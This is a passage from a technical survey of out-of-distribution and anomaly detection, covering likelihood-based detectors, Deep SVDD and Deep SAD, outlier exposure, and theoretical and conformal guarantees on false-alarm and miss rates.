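Zhang and colleagues produced the same effect with images. They treated a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 as the true distribution, drew 40,000 images from it and trained a second Glow on them. The second model fit those images less well than the first (3.67 bits per value against 3.45) but was better at detecting celebrity faces (AUROC of 0.98 against 0.96).

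Li and colleagues trained flows of various sizes on celebrity faces. The models with the lowest likelihoods on new faces were poor at detecting CIFAR-10 photographs, but beyond a certain point, AUROC fell as likelihood rose. They also tested a Diffusion Transformer trained on ImageNet. This model learns to remove noise from images, and they used its denoising error as the outlier score. It detected iNaturalist's wild species fairly well but failed badly on a collection of textures, because it could often denoise them accurately despite never having trained on that collection.

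Density can also reflect distinctions that are irrelevant to the detector's purpose. Li and colleagues imagine normal data with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If dogs and cats are equally common overall, and the breeds within each are equally common too, each dog breed is 100 times rarer than each cat breed. A density score then ranks every dog as more of an outlier than every cat, which doesn't help a detector meant to find other animals.

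### Whether the models are at fault

Zhang and colleagues attribute the house-number result to errors in the models. They argue that the true density of house-number images should be zero under the distribution of CIFAR-10 photographs, because nobody would expect to draw one from it.

Very small errors could make a model assign higher probability to outliers than to normal images. Suppose there are a million equally likely normal images and 10,000 possible outliers. A model that moves 1% of its probability from the normal images to the outliers, spread evenly, makes each outlier slightly more probable than each normal image. Yet the average log-likelihood of normal images falls by only 0.01 nats, and 99% of the images the model generates are still normal. With only 100 possible outliers, moving 0.01% of the probability is enough.

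This is compatible with the entropy identity. Training reduces D(P‖p), the misfit on normal data, but detection also depends on D(Q‖p), the misfit on outliers, which are absent from the training data. If the model correctly gave the outliers zero density, D(Q‖p) would be infinite and would outweigh any difference in entropy. Zhang and colleagues therefore explain the house numbers well, but not outliers that normal data could occasionally produce, as in the Gaussian example. In both cases, a designer cannot use the likelihood of new normal images to tell whether the detector will work.

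Zhang and colleagues also trained a PixelCNN++ model to give outlier images low likelihood. This removed the failure without lowering the likelihood of normal images, so a suitable model existed that ordinary training had not produced. This method requires examples of outliers.

### Repairs without examples of outliers

A typicality test flags an input if its log density is too far from the average for normal data in either direction. In the Gaussian example, it detects all the low-variance outliers. But it would accept an image whose 3,072 values all equal 1, because the squared length of this image is 3,072. Li and colleagues point out that the choice of what to test is arbitrary. A test of the average value, which is close to 0 for normal samples, would reject the image of ones but accept an image of zeros, which the typicality test rejects.

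Likelihood-ratio methods compare an image's likelihood under the model of normal data with its likelihood under a background model, such as a second generative model trained on altered or more varied images. A related method adjusts the likelihood for how well a standard image format compresses the image, to offset the higher likelihoods that simple images tend to receive.

Kim and Yoon compared these repairs on ten pairs of datasets, using a flow called ResFlow. The table gives the AUROC for five of the pairs, with the normal data named first. MNIST contains handwritten digits, FashionMNIST contains clothing and CelebA contains celebrity faces.

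| Score | CIFAR-10 / SVHN | CIFAR-10 / CelebA | FashionMNIST / MNIST | CelebA / CIFAR-10 | MNIST / FashionMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 0.03 | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.58 | 0.98 |
| Typicality of log density | 0.89 | 0.36 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.97 |
| Complexity correction | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.57 | 0.34 |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.97 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| Similarity in pretrained features | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

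Every repair fixes the house-number case but does worse than plain likelihood on at least one other pair. Zhang and colleagues had proved that some trade-off is unavoidable. A score reduces an image to one number, so there are always outliers that differ from normal data but produce the same distribution of scores. For density, rotating normal points onto a single line while keeping their distance from the origin can produce such outliers. Without an assumption about which outliers matter, no score is better than another across all outliers.

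Whether a fix works can also depend on the model. With CelebA as normal data and house numbers as outliers, the complexity correction had an AUROC of 0.80 in Kim and Yoon's tests but only 0.08 in *The Signal in the Noise* (2026), where Bomatter, Geary and Gouk used a different kind of flow.

Bomatter and colleagues propose a test that examines more than the length of z. If an image is normal and the flow is accurate, its 3,072 transformed values should look like independent draws from a standard Gaussian. The test uses one statistic to check the distribution of the values and another to check for correlations between them. The image of ones would clearly fail. With CIFAR-10 as normal data, the test detected house numbers with an AUROC of 0.946, compared with 0.790 for typicality and 0.105 for likelihood. For CelebA faces, its AUROC was only 0.671, though still well above the 0.421 for typicality.

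Because the threshold comes from a calibration set, an inaccurate flow leads to more misses, not more false alarms. The test tends to flag photographs with large areas of uniform background, because the flow doesn't turn such photographs into proper Gaussian noise.

Other recent scores use diffusion models. One called LMD masks parts of an image, fills them in with a diffusion model and measures how much the result differs from the original. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that, with CIFAR-10 as normal data, LMD had an AUROC of 0.992 on house numbers but 0.557 on faces. *EigenScore* (2025) uses the largest eigenvalues of a covariance matrix from the diffusion model, and improved AUROC by up to 5% over earlier diffusion scores in telling CIFAR-10 from the similar CIFAR-100. *DUO* (November 2026) had an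 average AUROC of 0.897 over 12 pairs, compared with 0.838 for EigenScore.

Some high figures come from differences in how the images were prepared. Bomatter and colleagues cite a diffusion score whose AUROC for CIFAR-10 against faces was 0.999 when its designers enlarged the smaller images, which blurred them. When they shrank the larger images instead, the AUROC fell to 0.502.

The method in the last row of the table used no generative model. Kim and Yoon took features from a network trained on ImageNet and scored each image by its similarity to the closest normal image. They had originally developed this similarity to decide how much noise to add to an image before measuring its likelihood. The method combining similarity and likelihood worked on all ten pairs, but no better than similarity alone. It worked about as well when the flow received only the noise. The likelihood did help when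 Kim and Yoon deliberately made the similarity unreliable, raising AUROC from 0.76 to between 0.78 and 0.82.

*Scaling Pretrained Representations* found a similar advantage for a Mahalanobis distance without class labels, using features from the pretrained network DINOv3. Its AUROC averaged 0.990 over nine pairs with one pass through the network, while LMD averaged 0.868 with about 10,000 passes. This distance is also a density score, based on a Gaussian fitted only to normal data, but it uses features that the network learned from a huge collection of other images. The result supports Le Lan and Dinh's point that much of the knowledge about outliers comes from the choice of representation. However, most of these pairs are easy, such as faces against house numbers. Detectors using a much larger DINOv3 network missed most outliers on the harder test with mislabelled ImageNet images.

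## Detectors trained on examples of what to reject

The image classifiers and generative models in the last two sections learned from normal data alone, so they missed many outliers. Designers often have some labelled anomalies too, such as a bank's records of past frauds or a factory's photographs of a few faulty parts. Adding these to the training data usually improves detection of the same kind of anomaly and closely related kinds. But it can also make a detector much worse at catching other kinds, especially when the labelled anomalies resemble normal data.

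### Deep SVDD and Deep SAD

Deep support vector data description (Deep SVDD) trains a neural network φ to turn normal inputs into points close to a fixed centre c. For n normal inputs, training minimises the average squared distance from the centre:

$$L_{\text{SVDD}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\|\phi(x_i)-c\|^2$$

The anomaly score is the distance from c. The network is meant to learn properties that normal inputs share, so that inputs without them land farther from c. The designer has to keep the network from mapping every input to c, which would minimise the loss but detect no anomalies.

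Deep semi-supervised anomaly detection (Deep SAD) also uses m labelled anomalies $\tilde x_j$ and pushes them away from the centre. Apart from constants, its loss is

$$L_{\text{SAD}} = L_{\text{SVDD}} + \frac{\eta}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\frac{1}{\|\phi(\tilde x_j)-c\|^2}$$

where η sets the weight of the anomalies. With η/m = 1, an anomaly at a squared distance of 10 adds only 0.1 to the loss, while one at 0.1 adds 10. The slope of the added term, which determines how hard training pushes, is 10,000 times steeper for the closer anomaly. Anomalies that the network already places far out therefore hardly change it, but anomalies that it confuses with normal data change it a great deal.

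The hypersphere classifier is similar to Deep SAD. It treats exp(−squared distance) as the probability that an input is normal and trains on both normal examples and examples to reject, using cross-entropy loss. Both methods keep the normal region compact. An ordinary two-class classifier divides the feature space with a flat boundary, so it accepts anything on the normal side, however far it is from the training data.

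### One kind of anomaly in training

Ye, Chen and Zheng (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Bias in Deep Anomaly Detection*, tested how training on labelled anomalies affects the detection of other kinds of anomaly. They chose one class of a dataset as normal and a second as the training anomaly. They trained one detector on the normal class alone and another on both classes, and set each threshold to give 5% false alarms. They then measured the share of each remaining class that each detector caught. Since both detectors have the same false-alarm rate, any harm from the labelled anomalies appears as additional misses.

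One of their datasets contains 100,000 recordings of cellular radio spectrum, each showing signal strength over time and frequency. Some show normal use, and the others show four kinds of misuse: two narrowband signals, and a wideband signal with and without an obstacle in its path. The table gives the share of each kind of misuse that Deep SVDD caught after training on normal recordings alone, and the share that Deep SAD caught after training on normal recordings and one kind of misuse.

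| Kind of misuse | Normal data only | Narrowband A added | Unobstructed wideband added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowband A | 3% | 99% | 6% |
| Narrowband B | 2% | 93% | 3% |
| Wideband, obstructed | 99% | 38% | 100% |
| Wideband, unobstructed | 99% | 50% | 100% |

Training the detector on one narrowband signal made both narrowband signals easy to detect, but the detector then missed at least half of the wideband misuse. Without that training, it would have caught nearly all of it. The average over the four kinds still rose from 51% to 70%, so a test that reported only the average would show a clear improvement.

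Ye and colleagues found the same pattern in Fashion-MNIST, a collection of 70,000 small greyscale pictures of clothing and accessories in ten classes. The normal class was tops, with 6,000 training images, and the labelled anomalies were 600 images of shirts, sneakers or both. They averaged the figures over 100 training runs.

| Class | Normal data only | Shirts added | Sneakers added | Half shirts, half sneakers |
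|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shirt | 9% | 71% | 11% | 69% |
| Pullover | 13% | 90% | 13% | 90% |
| Coat | 14% | 92% | 13% | 91% |
| Dress | 17% | 24% | 16% | 23% |
| Bag | 49% | 38% | 80% | 63% |
| Trousers | 32% | 7% | 31% | 5% |
| Boot | 92% | 29% | 100% | 95% |
| Sandal | 30% | 26% | 99% | 92% |
| Sneaker | 55% | 12% | 100% | 100% |

Training the detector to reject shirts helped it detect pullovers and coats, but reduced its detection of boots from 92% to 29% and of trousers almost to the 5% false-alarm rate. Average detection across the eight classes absent from training hardly changed, rising from 38% to 40%. Training it to reject sneakers improved detection of footwear and bags, and detection fell by no more than a percentage point for any class.

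Detection of classes absent from training also varied more between runs. After training with shirts, detection of boots had a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, compared with 1 point for shirts.

Detectors other than Deep SAD were also harmed. With shirts as the training anomalies, the hypersphere classifier caught only 27% of boots. Two detectors based on autoencoders, networks that compress an input and then reconstruct it, still caught 90% of boots, but their detection of trousers fell from 59% to 7% for one and 16% for the other.

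### When labelled anomalies do harm

Ye and colleagues conclude that labelled anomalies that resemble normal data are likely to harm detection of other kinds of anomaly. By pixel distance, shirts are much closer to tops than sneakers are (0.02 against 0.13), and the narrowband signals are closer to normal spectrum use than the wideband ones. Ye and colleagues suggest that anomalies close to normal data force larger changes in the scores, which fits the steep slope in Deep SAD's loss.

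Results on a set of satellite images also support this. With very damp grey soil as the normal class, training Deep SAD to reject the similar damp grey soil raised its detection of grey soil from 45% to 92% but lowered its detection of soil with vegetation stubble from 40% to 19%. Training it to reject the less similar red soil improved detection of every class, including stubble, where detection rose to 76%.

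The rule is based on only a few pairs of classes, and it has an exception. When Ye and colleagues trained the hypersphere classifier to reject sneakers, which look nothing like tops, its detection of trousers fell from 32% to 11%.

A designer can check beforehand whether the labelled anomalies resemble normal data, but not which unseen anomalies the detector will get worse at detecting. Similarity to the labelled anomalies is a rough guide at best. Dresses and bags are equally far from shirts in pixel distance, yet training with shirts as the labelled anomalies improved detection of dresses and reduced detection of bags.

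Narrowband examples do the most harm, but they are also the ones a designer has most reason to add. Without any examples, Deep SVDD caught only 3% of narrowband misuse, and adding examples raised detection greatly. It already caught 99% of wideband misuse, so labelled recordings of that would help little. A designer could run both the detector trained with examples and the one trained without, and raise an alarm when either fires. This would keep the good results of each but could double the false-alarm rate to 10%.

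Mixing the two kinds of training anomaly worked better than using shirts alone. With half shirts and half sneakers, the detector caught most footwear, pullovers and coats. Detection of trousers still got worse, as it did with every mixture Ye and colleagues tried.

To measure such side effects, a designer needs labelled examples of the anomalies that will arrive in use. Ye and colleagues prove that the number of test inputs sufficient to estimate the difference between two detectors to within ε grows in proportion to 1/(α²ε²), where α is the share of test inputs that are anomalies. That number is about a hundred times larger if anomalies make up 1% of the test inputs instead of 10%. The proof also assumes that the test anomalies are representative, which nobody can ensure for kinds of anomaly that have not yet appeared.

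### Why one kind of anomaly hides another

The best detector for one kind of anomaly can miss others, as in the two-dimensional example in the first section. Lau, Zhou and colleagues (2025) give an example with blood pressure in *Bridging Unsupervised and Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection*. If all the labelled patients have high blood pressure, a reading far below the normal range is still more likely to come from a healthy person than from one of them, so the detector accepts it.

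Their remedy is to add random synthetic anomalies, drawn evenly from the whole range of possible inputs. If a share s of the training anomalies are real and have density $h_-$, and the synthetic ones have density u, the anomaly class as a whole has density

$$h_2(x) = s\,h_-(x) + (1-s)\,u(x)$$

The second term keeps $h_2$ from approaching zero, so any region where normal data are rare enough counts as anomalous.

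Suppose healthy readings follow N(0,1) on a standardised scale and labelled patients follow N(3,1). At 5% false alarms, the best detector for the labelled patients catches 91% of them and practically none of a new group at N(−3,1). If half of the training anomalies are instead synthetic and spread evenly between −10 and 10, the best detector for this mixture flags readings above 1.72 or below −2.44, which catches 90% of the labelled patients and 71% of the new group. A detector that used only the distance from zero would catch 85% of each group.

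Lau and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, a neural network trained this way approaches the best classifier for the mixture of known and synthetic anomalies as the training data grow. The guarantee therefore covers new anomalies only to the extent that the evenly spread synthetic ones represent them. The paper reports consistent improvements on five real datasets.

Learned detectors also pick up simple cues from narrow examples. *Reimagining Anomalies* (Liznerski, Varshneya and colleagues, 2024) used handwritten digits in seven colours. An image was normal if the digit was red or was a 1, so a green 7 was an anomaly. A classifier trained with a broad set of coloured letters as outliers reached an AUROC of 0.98. When the researchers trained it with only blue anomalies, the AUROC fell to 0.75.

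They then trained a second network to alter anomalies until the classifier accepted them. For the classifier trained on letters, the alterations turned digits red or turned them into ones, as they should. For the other classifier, the alterations produced roughly sensible results only for a blue digit. A cyan five or a yellow eight did not become a normal-looking image, which suggests that the classifier had mainly learned to detect blue. Classifiers for malicious prompts can similarly learn the peculiarities of a training dataset.

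The paper takes this as a reason to use specialised anomaly detectors. But both detectors it compared were ordinary classifiers that differed only in their training outliers. The experiment is better evidence for using varied examples, particularly since Deep SAD, a specialised method, showed a similar bias in the tests by Ye and colleagues.

### Outlier exposure

Evenly spread noise works for blood pressure but not for images, because covering a space of thousands of dimensions would take an impossible number of samples. Real photographs of other things are more practical. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) proposed using a large, varied collection of them and gave the technique its name, outlier exposure.

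For a classifier with K classes, outlier exposure adds a second term to the usual training loss:

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \text{normal}}\,\ell(f(x),y) + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim \text{outliers}}\,\ell(f(x'),u)$$

Here ℓ is the cross-entropy between the network's probabilities and a target, u is the uniform distribution, which gives each of the K classes probability 1/K, and α sets the weight of the outliers. The first term trains the network to classify normal images, and the second trains it to spread its probability evenly across the classes for outliers. With ten classes, if the network gives an outlier 98% for one class and splits the other 2% evenly among the rest, the loss for that outlier is 5.5. The loss falls to its minimum of 2.3 when every class gets 10%. If the training works, outliers get a low maximum softmax probability, so the detector can flag them.

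The strongest evidence for this approach comes from Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues (2022), in *Exposing Outlier Exposure*. They treated each class of a dataset in turn as normal and all the other classes as test anomalies, which they excluded from the training outliers. The table gives average AUROCs.

| Normal data (one class at a time) | Training outliers | Deep SVDD, no outliers | Hypersphere classifier | Ordinary classifier |
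|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-30 (photographs) | Other ImageNet classes | 0.611 | 0.973 | 0.977 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | Varied internet images | 0.648 | 0.959 | 0.961 |
| CUB (bird species) | Other ImageNet classes | 0.590 | 0.832 | 0.841 |
| Textures | Other ImageNet classes | 0.568 | 0.727 | 0.733 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Greyscale photographs | 0.863 | 0.873 | 0.864 |

The best earlier method that used no outliers had an AUROC of 0.916 on ImageNet-30. An ordinary classifier trained with about 256 random outlier images beat this, which is surprising because so few images cover only a tiny part of what differs from the normal class. The hypersphere classifier did better than the ordinary classifier only with very few outliers, up to about 8 images on CIFAR-10 and about 32 on ImageNet-30 and the birds. More varied outliers generally helped, but outliers from a single class still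 worked fairly well.

These results are hard to reconcile with the harm Ye and colleagues found, but the two experiments differ. Liznerski and colleagues used outliers from a broad collection, and their averages over all anomaly classes could hide losses on some classes, as in the spectrum data. Their training outliers probably also included classes related to the test anomalies, since the larger ImageNet collection has thousands of classes. On Fashion-MNIST, which both groups used, greyscale photographs brought almost no improvement over Deep SVDD.

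The hypersphere classifier could reach an AUROC of 0.793 on ten ImageNet classes with only one outlier image per class. But the researchers chose each image by searching for the one that gave the best result on the test anomalies, which no designer could do beforehand. When they searched for the worst image instead, the hypersphere classifier's AUROC was 0.392 and the ordinary classifier's was 0.263, both worse than chance. The worst images often had colours similar to those of the normal class, which agrees with Ye and colleagues' warning about anomalies that resemble normal data.

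Photographs help little as outliers when anomalies are subtle. On pictures of manufactured objects such as screws, where the anomalies are defects, the hypersphere classifier scored about 0.70 with the full set of ImageNet outliers, compared with about 0.99 for a leading specialised method. Adding more outliers made little difference, presumably because a network can tell cats and trucks from screws without learning what a damaged thread looks like. Detectors also needed more outliers when the normal data combined many classes.

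The benchmark has since become easy. Liznerski and colleagues also tested CLIP, a model trained on 400 million pairs of images and text, by comparing each picture with two phrases, "a photo of a [class name]" and "a photo of something". CLIP scored 0.999 on ImageNet-30 without any training on normal images or outliers, but only 0.590 on handwritten digits.

### How many examples a detector needs

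Outside photography, designers usually have only a few real anomalies to train on. *Evaluating Anomaly Detectors for Simulated Highly Imbalanced Industrial Classification Problems* (2026) found that, on simulated industrial data, methods that use no labelled anomalies worked best until about 20 to 50 anomalies were available. Above that, ordinary classifiers worked best when the data had few features, and methods that combine labelled anomalies with a model of normal data worked best when it had more.

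*Rethinking Weak Supervision in Anomaly Detection* (Yao, Hou and colleagues, 2026) compared 36 methods on 61 datasets. Its main measure was the area under the precision-recall curve, which reflects both the share of alarms that are true and the share of anomalies caught. On tabular data with only 1% of the training anomalies labelled, the specialised method DevNet scored 0.555 and CatBoost, a general classifier built from decision trees, scored 0.521. With 10% labelled, CatBoost scored 0.715 and DevNet 0.666. Deep SAD scored well below both in each case.

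General classifiers also overtook the specialised methods when the test anomalies differed from the training anomalies. This is evidence against the intuition that a compact normal region protects better against unfamiliar anomalies. Liznerski and colleagues had already found that this intuition is wrong for photographs once a designer has a few dozen outliers.

### The limits of broad outlier sets

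Li and colleagues tested outlier exposure with a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, using small photographs from other classes as outliers. Outlier exposure improved detection on most of the six test sets, which included house numbers, textures and scenes. It did not improve detection of handwritten digits, probably because digits look unlike the photographs used as outliers.

Outlier exposure also lowered the network's classification accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, and lowered it by more than 10% on familiar classes with a changed appearance, such as photographs from other collections or images with added blur, snow or compression. The second term in the loss trains the network to be unsure about a wide range of pictures, which seems to make it less sure about unusual pictures of cats and trucks too. Li and colleagues did not measure false alarms here, but a detector that flags low confidence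 would probably flag more of these images as well. For a system that should keep working in bad weather, the lower accuracy and any extra false alarms could outweigh the benefit of catching more outliers.

Another option is to give the classifier an explicit "other" class. This addresses Li and colleagues' main objection to reusing classifiers, because training now pushes the network to learn features that separate known classes from other things. In their experiment, the known classes were keyboards and porcupines, and the "other" class contained cups and skyscrapers. They tested the network on the remaining 96 classes of CIFAR-100.

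The network recognised bottles and cans, which resemble cups, as "other", but it often failed to do so for hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. Using only two classes of outliers is a severe test, since a designer would normally supply many more. But Li and colleagues doubt that any collection can be representative when the outliers differ each time, as they do for a self-driving car.

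A broad collection of outliers may not exist. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) mentions translation from less widely spoken languages, and recordings of faulty industrial machines, which are rare because the machines seldom break down. The paper's detector, also called AP-OOD, can work with or without outliers. It flags unfamiliar texts using the numbers a language model uses to represent each word or part of a word. Earlier detectors averaged these numbers over the whole text, which can hide an anomaly, so AP-OOD learns which parts to give more weight.

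Hofmann and colleagues tested AP-OOD on a model that summarises BBC news, using other newspapers, Reddit posts and chat conversations as outliers. After training on normal texts alone, AP-OOD missed 4.7% of outliers at a 5% false-alarm rate, compared with 27.8% for Deep SVDD. Modelling normal data better thus made detection much better without any examples of what to reject. Adding up to 10,000 varied web texts as training outliers raised AP-OOD's AUROC further.

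They warn that the choice of training outliers determines the detector's boundary, which may be in the wrong place for other outliers that appear in use. They also consider it unclear how far good results on particular test sets show that a detector can recognize unfamiliar texts in general, because most plausible outliers remain untested.

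## What can be guaranteed when the outliers are unknown

Some questions that tests on particular outliers leave open can be answered mathematically. No detector has a low miss rate against every possible kind of outlier unless it flags everything. But a designer can guarantee a false-alarm rate without knowing anything about the outliers, as long as normal data stay the same. To guarantee a miss rate, the designer needs either assumptions about the outliers or data that contain them.

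### Outliers inside the accepted region

A detector with a fixed threshold flags some of the possible inputs and accepts the rest. If every outlier is among the inputs it accepts, it misses them all. *GradPCA* (2025) states a version of this as a theorem: for any detector and any normal data, there is a distribution of outliers on which the detector does no better than random guessing.

Some of these misses come only from not knowing where the outliers are. The distance detector in the first section accepts everything within 2.45 of the origin. If all outliers lie within 0.1 of the point (1,1), the detector misses all of them. A detector that flagged only that disc would catch them all and raise false alarms on fewer than 0.2% of normal inputs.

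Other misses are unavoidable even if the designer knows the outliers' distribution exactly. Let P be the distribution of normal data and Q that of the outliers. The total variation distance TV(P,Q) is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q assign to the same region. For the region that a detector flags, P assigns the false-alarm rate F, and Q assigns 1 − M, where M is the miss rate. The difference is at most TV(P,Q), so

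$$F + M \ge 1 - \mathrm{TV}(P,Q)$$

If normal inputs follow N(0,1) and outliers follow N(1,1), the total variation distance between them is 0.38, so the false-alarm and miss rates add up to at least 0.62. A threshold of 0.5 achieves this minimum, with both rates at 31%. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the best test misses 74% of the outliers. If the outliers follow N(3,1) instead, the minimum sum is 0.13. Below a radio receiver's SNR wall, some possible signal has exactly the same distribution as some possible noise, so the minimum sum that any test can guarantee is 1.

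Processing the inputs can reduce the total variation distance but never increase it, which Barber and Tibshirani (2025) call information monotonicity in *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction*. The bound therefore also applies to a network's features, such as those that hardly differed between dogs and cats.

### What "learnable" means

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, studied when an algorithm that trains only on normal data can approach the best possible detector. The designer specifies which pairs of normal data and outliers could occur, and a set H of decision rules from which the algorithm chooses. With a single normal class, a rule h has the risk

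$$R_\pi(h) = (1-\pi)\,F(h) + \pi\,M(h)$$

where π is the share of outliers among the inputs. Detection is learnable if some algorithm, given n normal examples, has an expected risk within ε(n) of the lowest risk in H, and ε(n) falls to zero as n grows. The same ε(n) has to hold for every pair that could occur. Fang and colleagues mostly assume that π is unknown and could have any value below 1.

They derive a necessary condition:

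$$\inf_{h\in H} R_\pi(h) = (1-\pi)\inf_{h\in H}F(h) + \pi\inf_{h\in H}M(h)$$

Normal examples contain no information about π, so the algorithm returns the same rule whatever π is. That rule must therefore have both nearly the lowest possible false-alarm rate, in case outliers are very rare, and nearly the lowest possible miss rate, in case almost every input is an outlier.

Overlap between normal data and outliers makes this impossible. Suppose H includes one rule that accepts everything, so it raises no false alarms, and another that flags everything, so it misses no outliers. The right-hand side is then zero. For N(0,1) and N(1,1) with π = ½, the left-hand side is half the minimum sum of the two error rates, which is 0.31. Because some of the possible distributions overlap, Fang and colleagues conclude that detection is not learnable over all of them, for any H whose rules differ in what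 they flag.

This is a strict standard. Outliers drawn from N(3,1) also overlap with normal data, so detecting them is not learnable in this sense. Yet a simple threshold catches 91% of them at a 5% false-alarm rate. The theorem rules out a detector that is close to optimal for every share of outliers, but a designer may not need one.

The extended version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), proves similar results for AUROC, which does not depend on π. In the earlier one-dimensional example, outliers drawn from N(2,1) and outliers drawn from N(−2,1) had different best rankings. An algorithm trained only on normal data must use one ranking for both.

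Detection can still be unlearnable when outliers do not overlap with ordinary inputs. The VC dimension of a set of rules is the largest number of points that the rules can divide into accepted and flagged in every possible way. In ordinary classification, a set of rules is learnable if its VC dimension is finite, but Fang and colleagues prove that this is not enough for outlier detection. For fully connected neural networks, detection without overlap is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite.

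Digital images meet that condition, but this is little help because there are so many possible images, about 10^7,398 at the size used in CIFAR-10. An algorithm that accepts only exact copies of its training images never misses an outlier, but its false-alarm rate falls to zero only after it has seen nearly every normal image that could occur.

More useful conditions restrict the outliers. If the designer considers only finitely many distributions of normal data, in a bounded space, detection is learnable exactly when each distribution has a single rule that is nearly the best for both the normal data and every kind of outlier that could appear with them. Learning is also possible if some rule in a limited set perfectly separates normal data from outliers and the data cannot concentrate in arbitrarily small regions. Fang and colleagues infer that no algorithm will work everywhere, and they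 leave open whether detecting outliers close to normal data is feasible.

### Assumptions that make learning possible

In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) allow the number of examples needed to depend on the data, instead of requiring one number that suffices in every case. They also assume the share of outliers is known, which makes detection learnable in some cases with overlap. The table gives their main results for cases without overlap.

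| Assumption, besides no overlap | Learnable | One sample size for all cases |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | No |
| A gap wider than a known distance τ | Yes | If normal data fit within a known diameter |
| Smooth density of normal data or of outliers, with known limits | Yes | If normal data fit within a known diameter |
| Convex region of normal data | Not in two or more dimensions | Not in two or more dimensions |
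| Convex region and a continuous density of normal data | Yes | Not in two or more dimensions |

The negative result in the first row disproves Fang and colleagues' conjecture that finite VC dimension is enough when some rule separates the two groups perfectly. Garov and Chaudhuri's counterexample uses a set of rules with VC dimension 1, each of which accepts every number from 0 to 1 except one. In a simple version, normal data are spread evenly over the interval and every outlier equals the missing number, so a detector cannot identify that number from normal examples. A detector that accepts a share A of the interval has a false-alarm rate of 1 − A and, averaged over the possible missing numbers, a miss rate of A, so the two rates always sum to 1, as they do for random guessing.

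If the gap between normal data and outliers is wider than τ, the detector can accept everything within τ of a training example. No outlier is that close to normal data, so it never accepts one, and false alarms become rarer with more examples. But it can need an enormous number of examples. If normal data fill a square with sides of length 1 and τ is 0.1, accepting 95% of them takes at least 31 examples. In a ten-dimensional cube with sides of the same length, it takes at least 3.7 billion. Real images probably occupy far fewer dimensions than they have pixels, which would reduce the number needed, but the designer would still have to know τ.

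If the normal region is convex, meaning it contains the straight line between any two of its points, the algorithm can accept the smallest convex shape around its normal examples. This rule also never accepts an outlier. But if the normal data lie almost entirely on a circle, it can reject nearly all new normal data, because a polygon with its corners on the circle touches the circle nowhere else. Requiring the normal data to have a continuous density excludes this case.

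*Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) treats a closely related problem, in which the learner knows that the normal region belongs to a certain family. The natural strategy is to accept only points that lie in every region consistent with the examples, which ensures that no outlier is accepted. If the family consists of upright rectangles, the accepted region is the smallest rectangle around the examples. A new normal input falls outside it only if it lies farther left, right, up or down than all n examples, which has a probability of at most 4/(n+1). With 399 examples, the false-alarm rate is therefore at most 1% on average.

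The same strategy fails if the family consists of all regions on one side of a straight line. An algorithm with labelled examples from both sides can learn the line, since the family's VC dimension is only 3. With examples from only one side, the algorithm also needs the intersections of these regions to have finite VC dimension. Their VC dimension is infinite because they include polygons with any number of corners. Ben-David and colleagues also solved a long-open version of the problem in which the learner must return a member of the family, and found families that only a randomized algorithm can learn.

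### Controlling false alarms with conformal p-values

The false-alarm guarantee for the rectangle depends only on the order of the points. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and collaborators developed in the early 2000s, applies this reasoning to any score. The designer calculates the scores s₁, …, sₙ of a calibration set. If higher scores are more anomalous, a new input with score s has the conformal p-value

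$$p = \frac{1+\#\{i : s_i \ge s\}}{n+1}$$

and the detector raises an alarm when p is at most the target rate α. The added 1 keeps p above zero, much as in the estimates from time slides.

The proof assumes that if the new input is normal, the n + 1 scores are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering is equally likely. Without ties, the new score is then equally likely to have any rank r from 1 (the highest) to n + 1, and its p-value is r/(n+1). The detector raises an alarm when r ≤ α(n+1). At most α(n+1) of the n + 1 ranks meet this condition, so the probability of a false alarm is at most α. Ties can only make p larger, so the bound still holds. The guarantee doesn't depend on the outliers or the quality of the score, so it holds even for a useless score that catches few outliers.

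With 999 calibration inputs and a 1% target, the detector flags a new input when its score is among the ten highest of the 1,000. The false-alarm rate is exactly 1% on average over all possible calibration sets, but a designer has only one set, whose rate may be higher or lower. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) uses an earlier result that the rate for a single calibration set follows a Beta distribution, here Beta(10, 990), which has a standard deviation of 0.31 percentage points. About nine in ten calibration sets give a rate between 0.5% and 1.6%. With 9,999 inputs, the standard deviation falls to 0.1 points.

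Bates and colleagues also adjust the p-values so that the guarantee holds for a chosen share of calibration sets, such as 90%, instead of on average. With 1,000 calibration inputs, a p-value of 0.025 becomes 0.038, so the detector catches fewer outliers.

Very low false-alarm rates require very large calibration sets, because p can't be smaller than 1/(n+1). A target of one false alarm in 100,000, as in Axelsson's example of intrusion detection, requires at least 99,999 normal inputs. Keeping the relative variation at about 30%, as in the example above, requires about a million of them.

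To limit the share of alarms that are false, a designer can apply the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure to a batch of m inputs. It sorts the p-values, finds the largest k for which the kth smallest is at most qk/m, and flags the k inputs with the smallest p-values. Bates and colleagues prove that, averaged over calibration sets, the expected share of false alarms is at most q. If 20 of a million records are attacks and q = 10%, flagging 20 records requires p-values of at most 2 in a million, and therefore at least 499,999 calibration records.

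Some ways of combining p-values raise too many false alarms because the p-values all depend on the same calibration set. For example, Fisher's method tests whether a batch contains any outliers. When a batch of normal inputs is three times as large as the calibration set, the test raises a false alarm about 20.5% of the time, rather than the nominal 5%.

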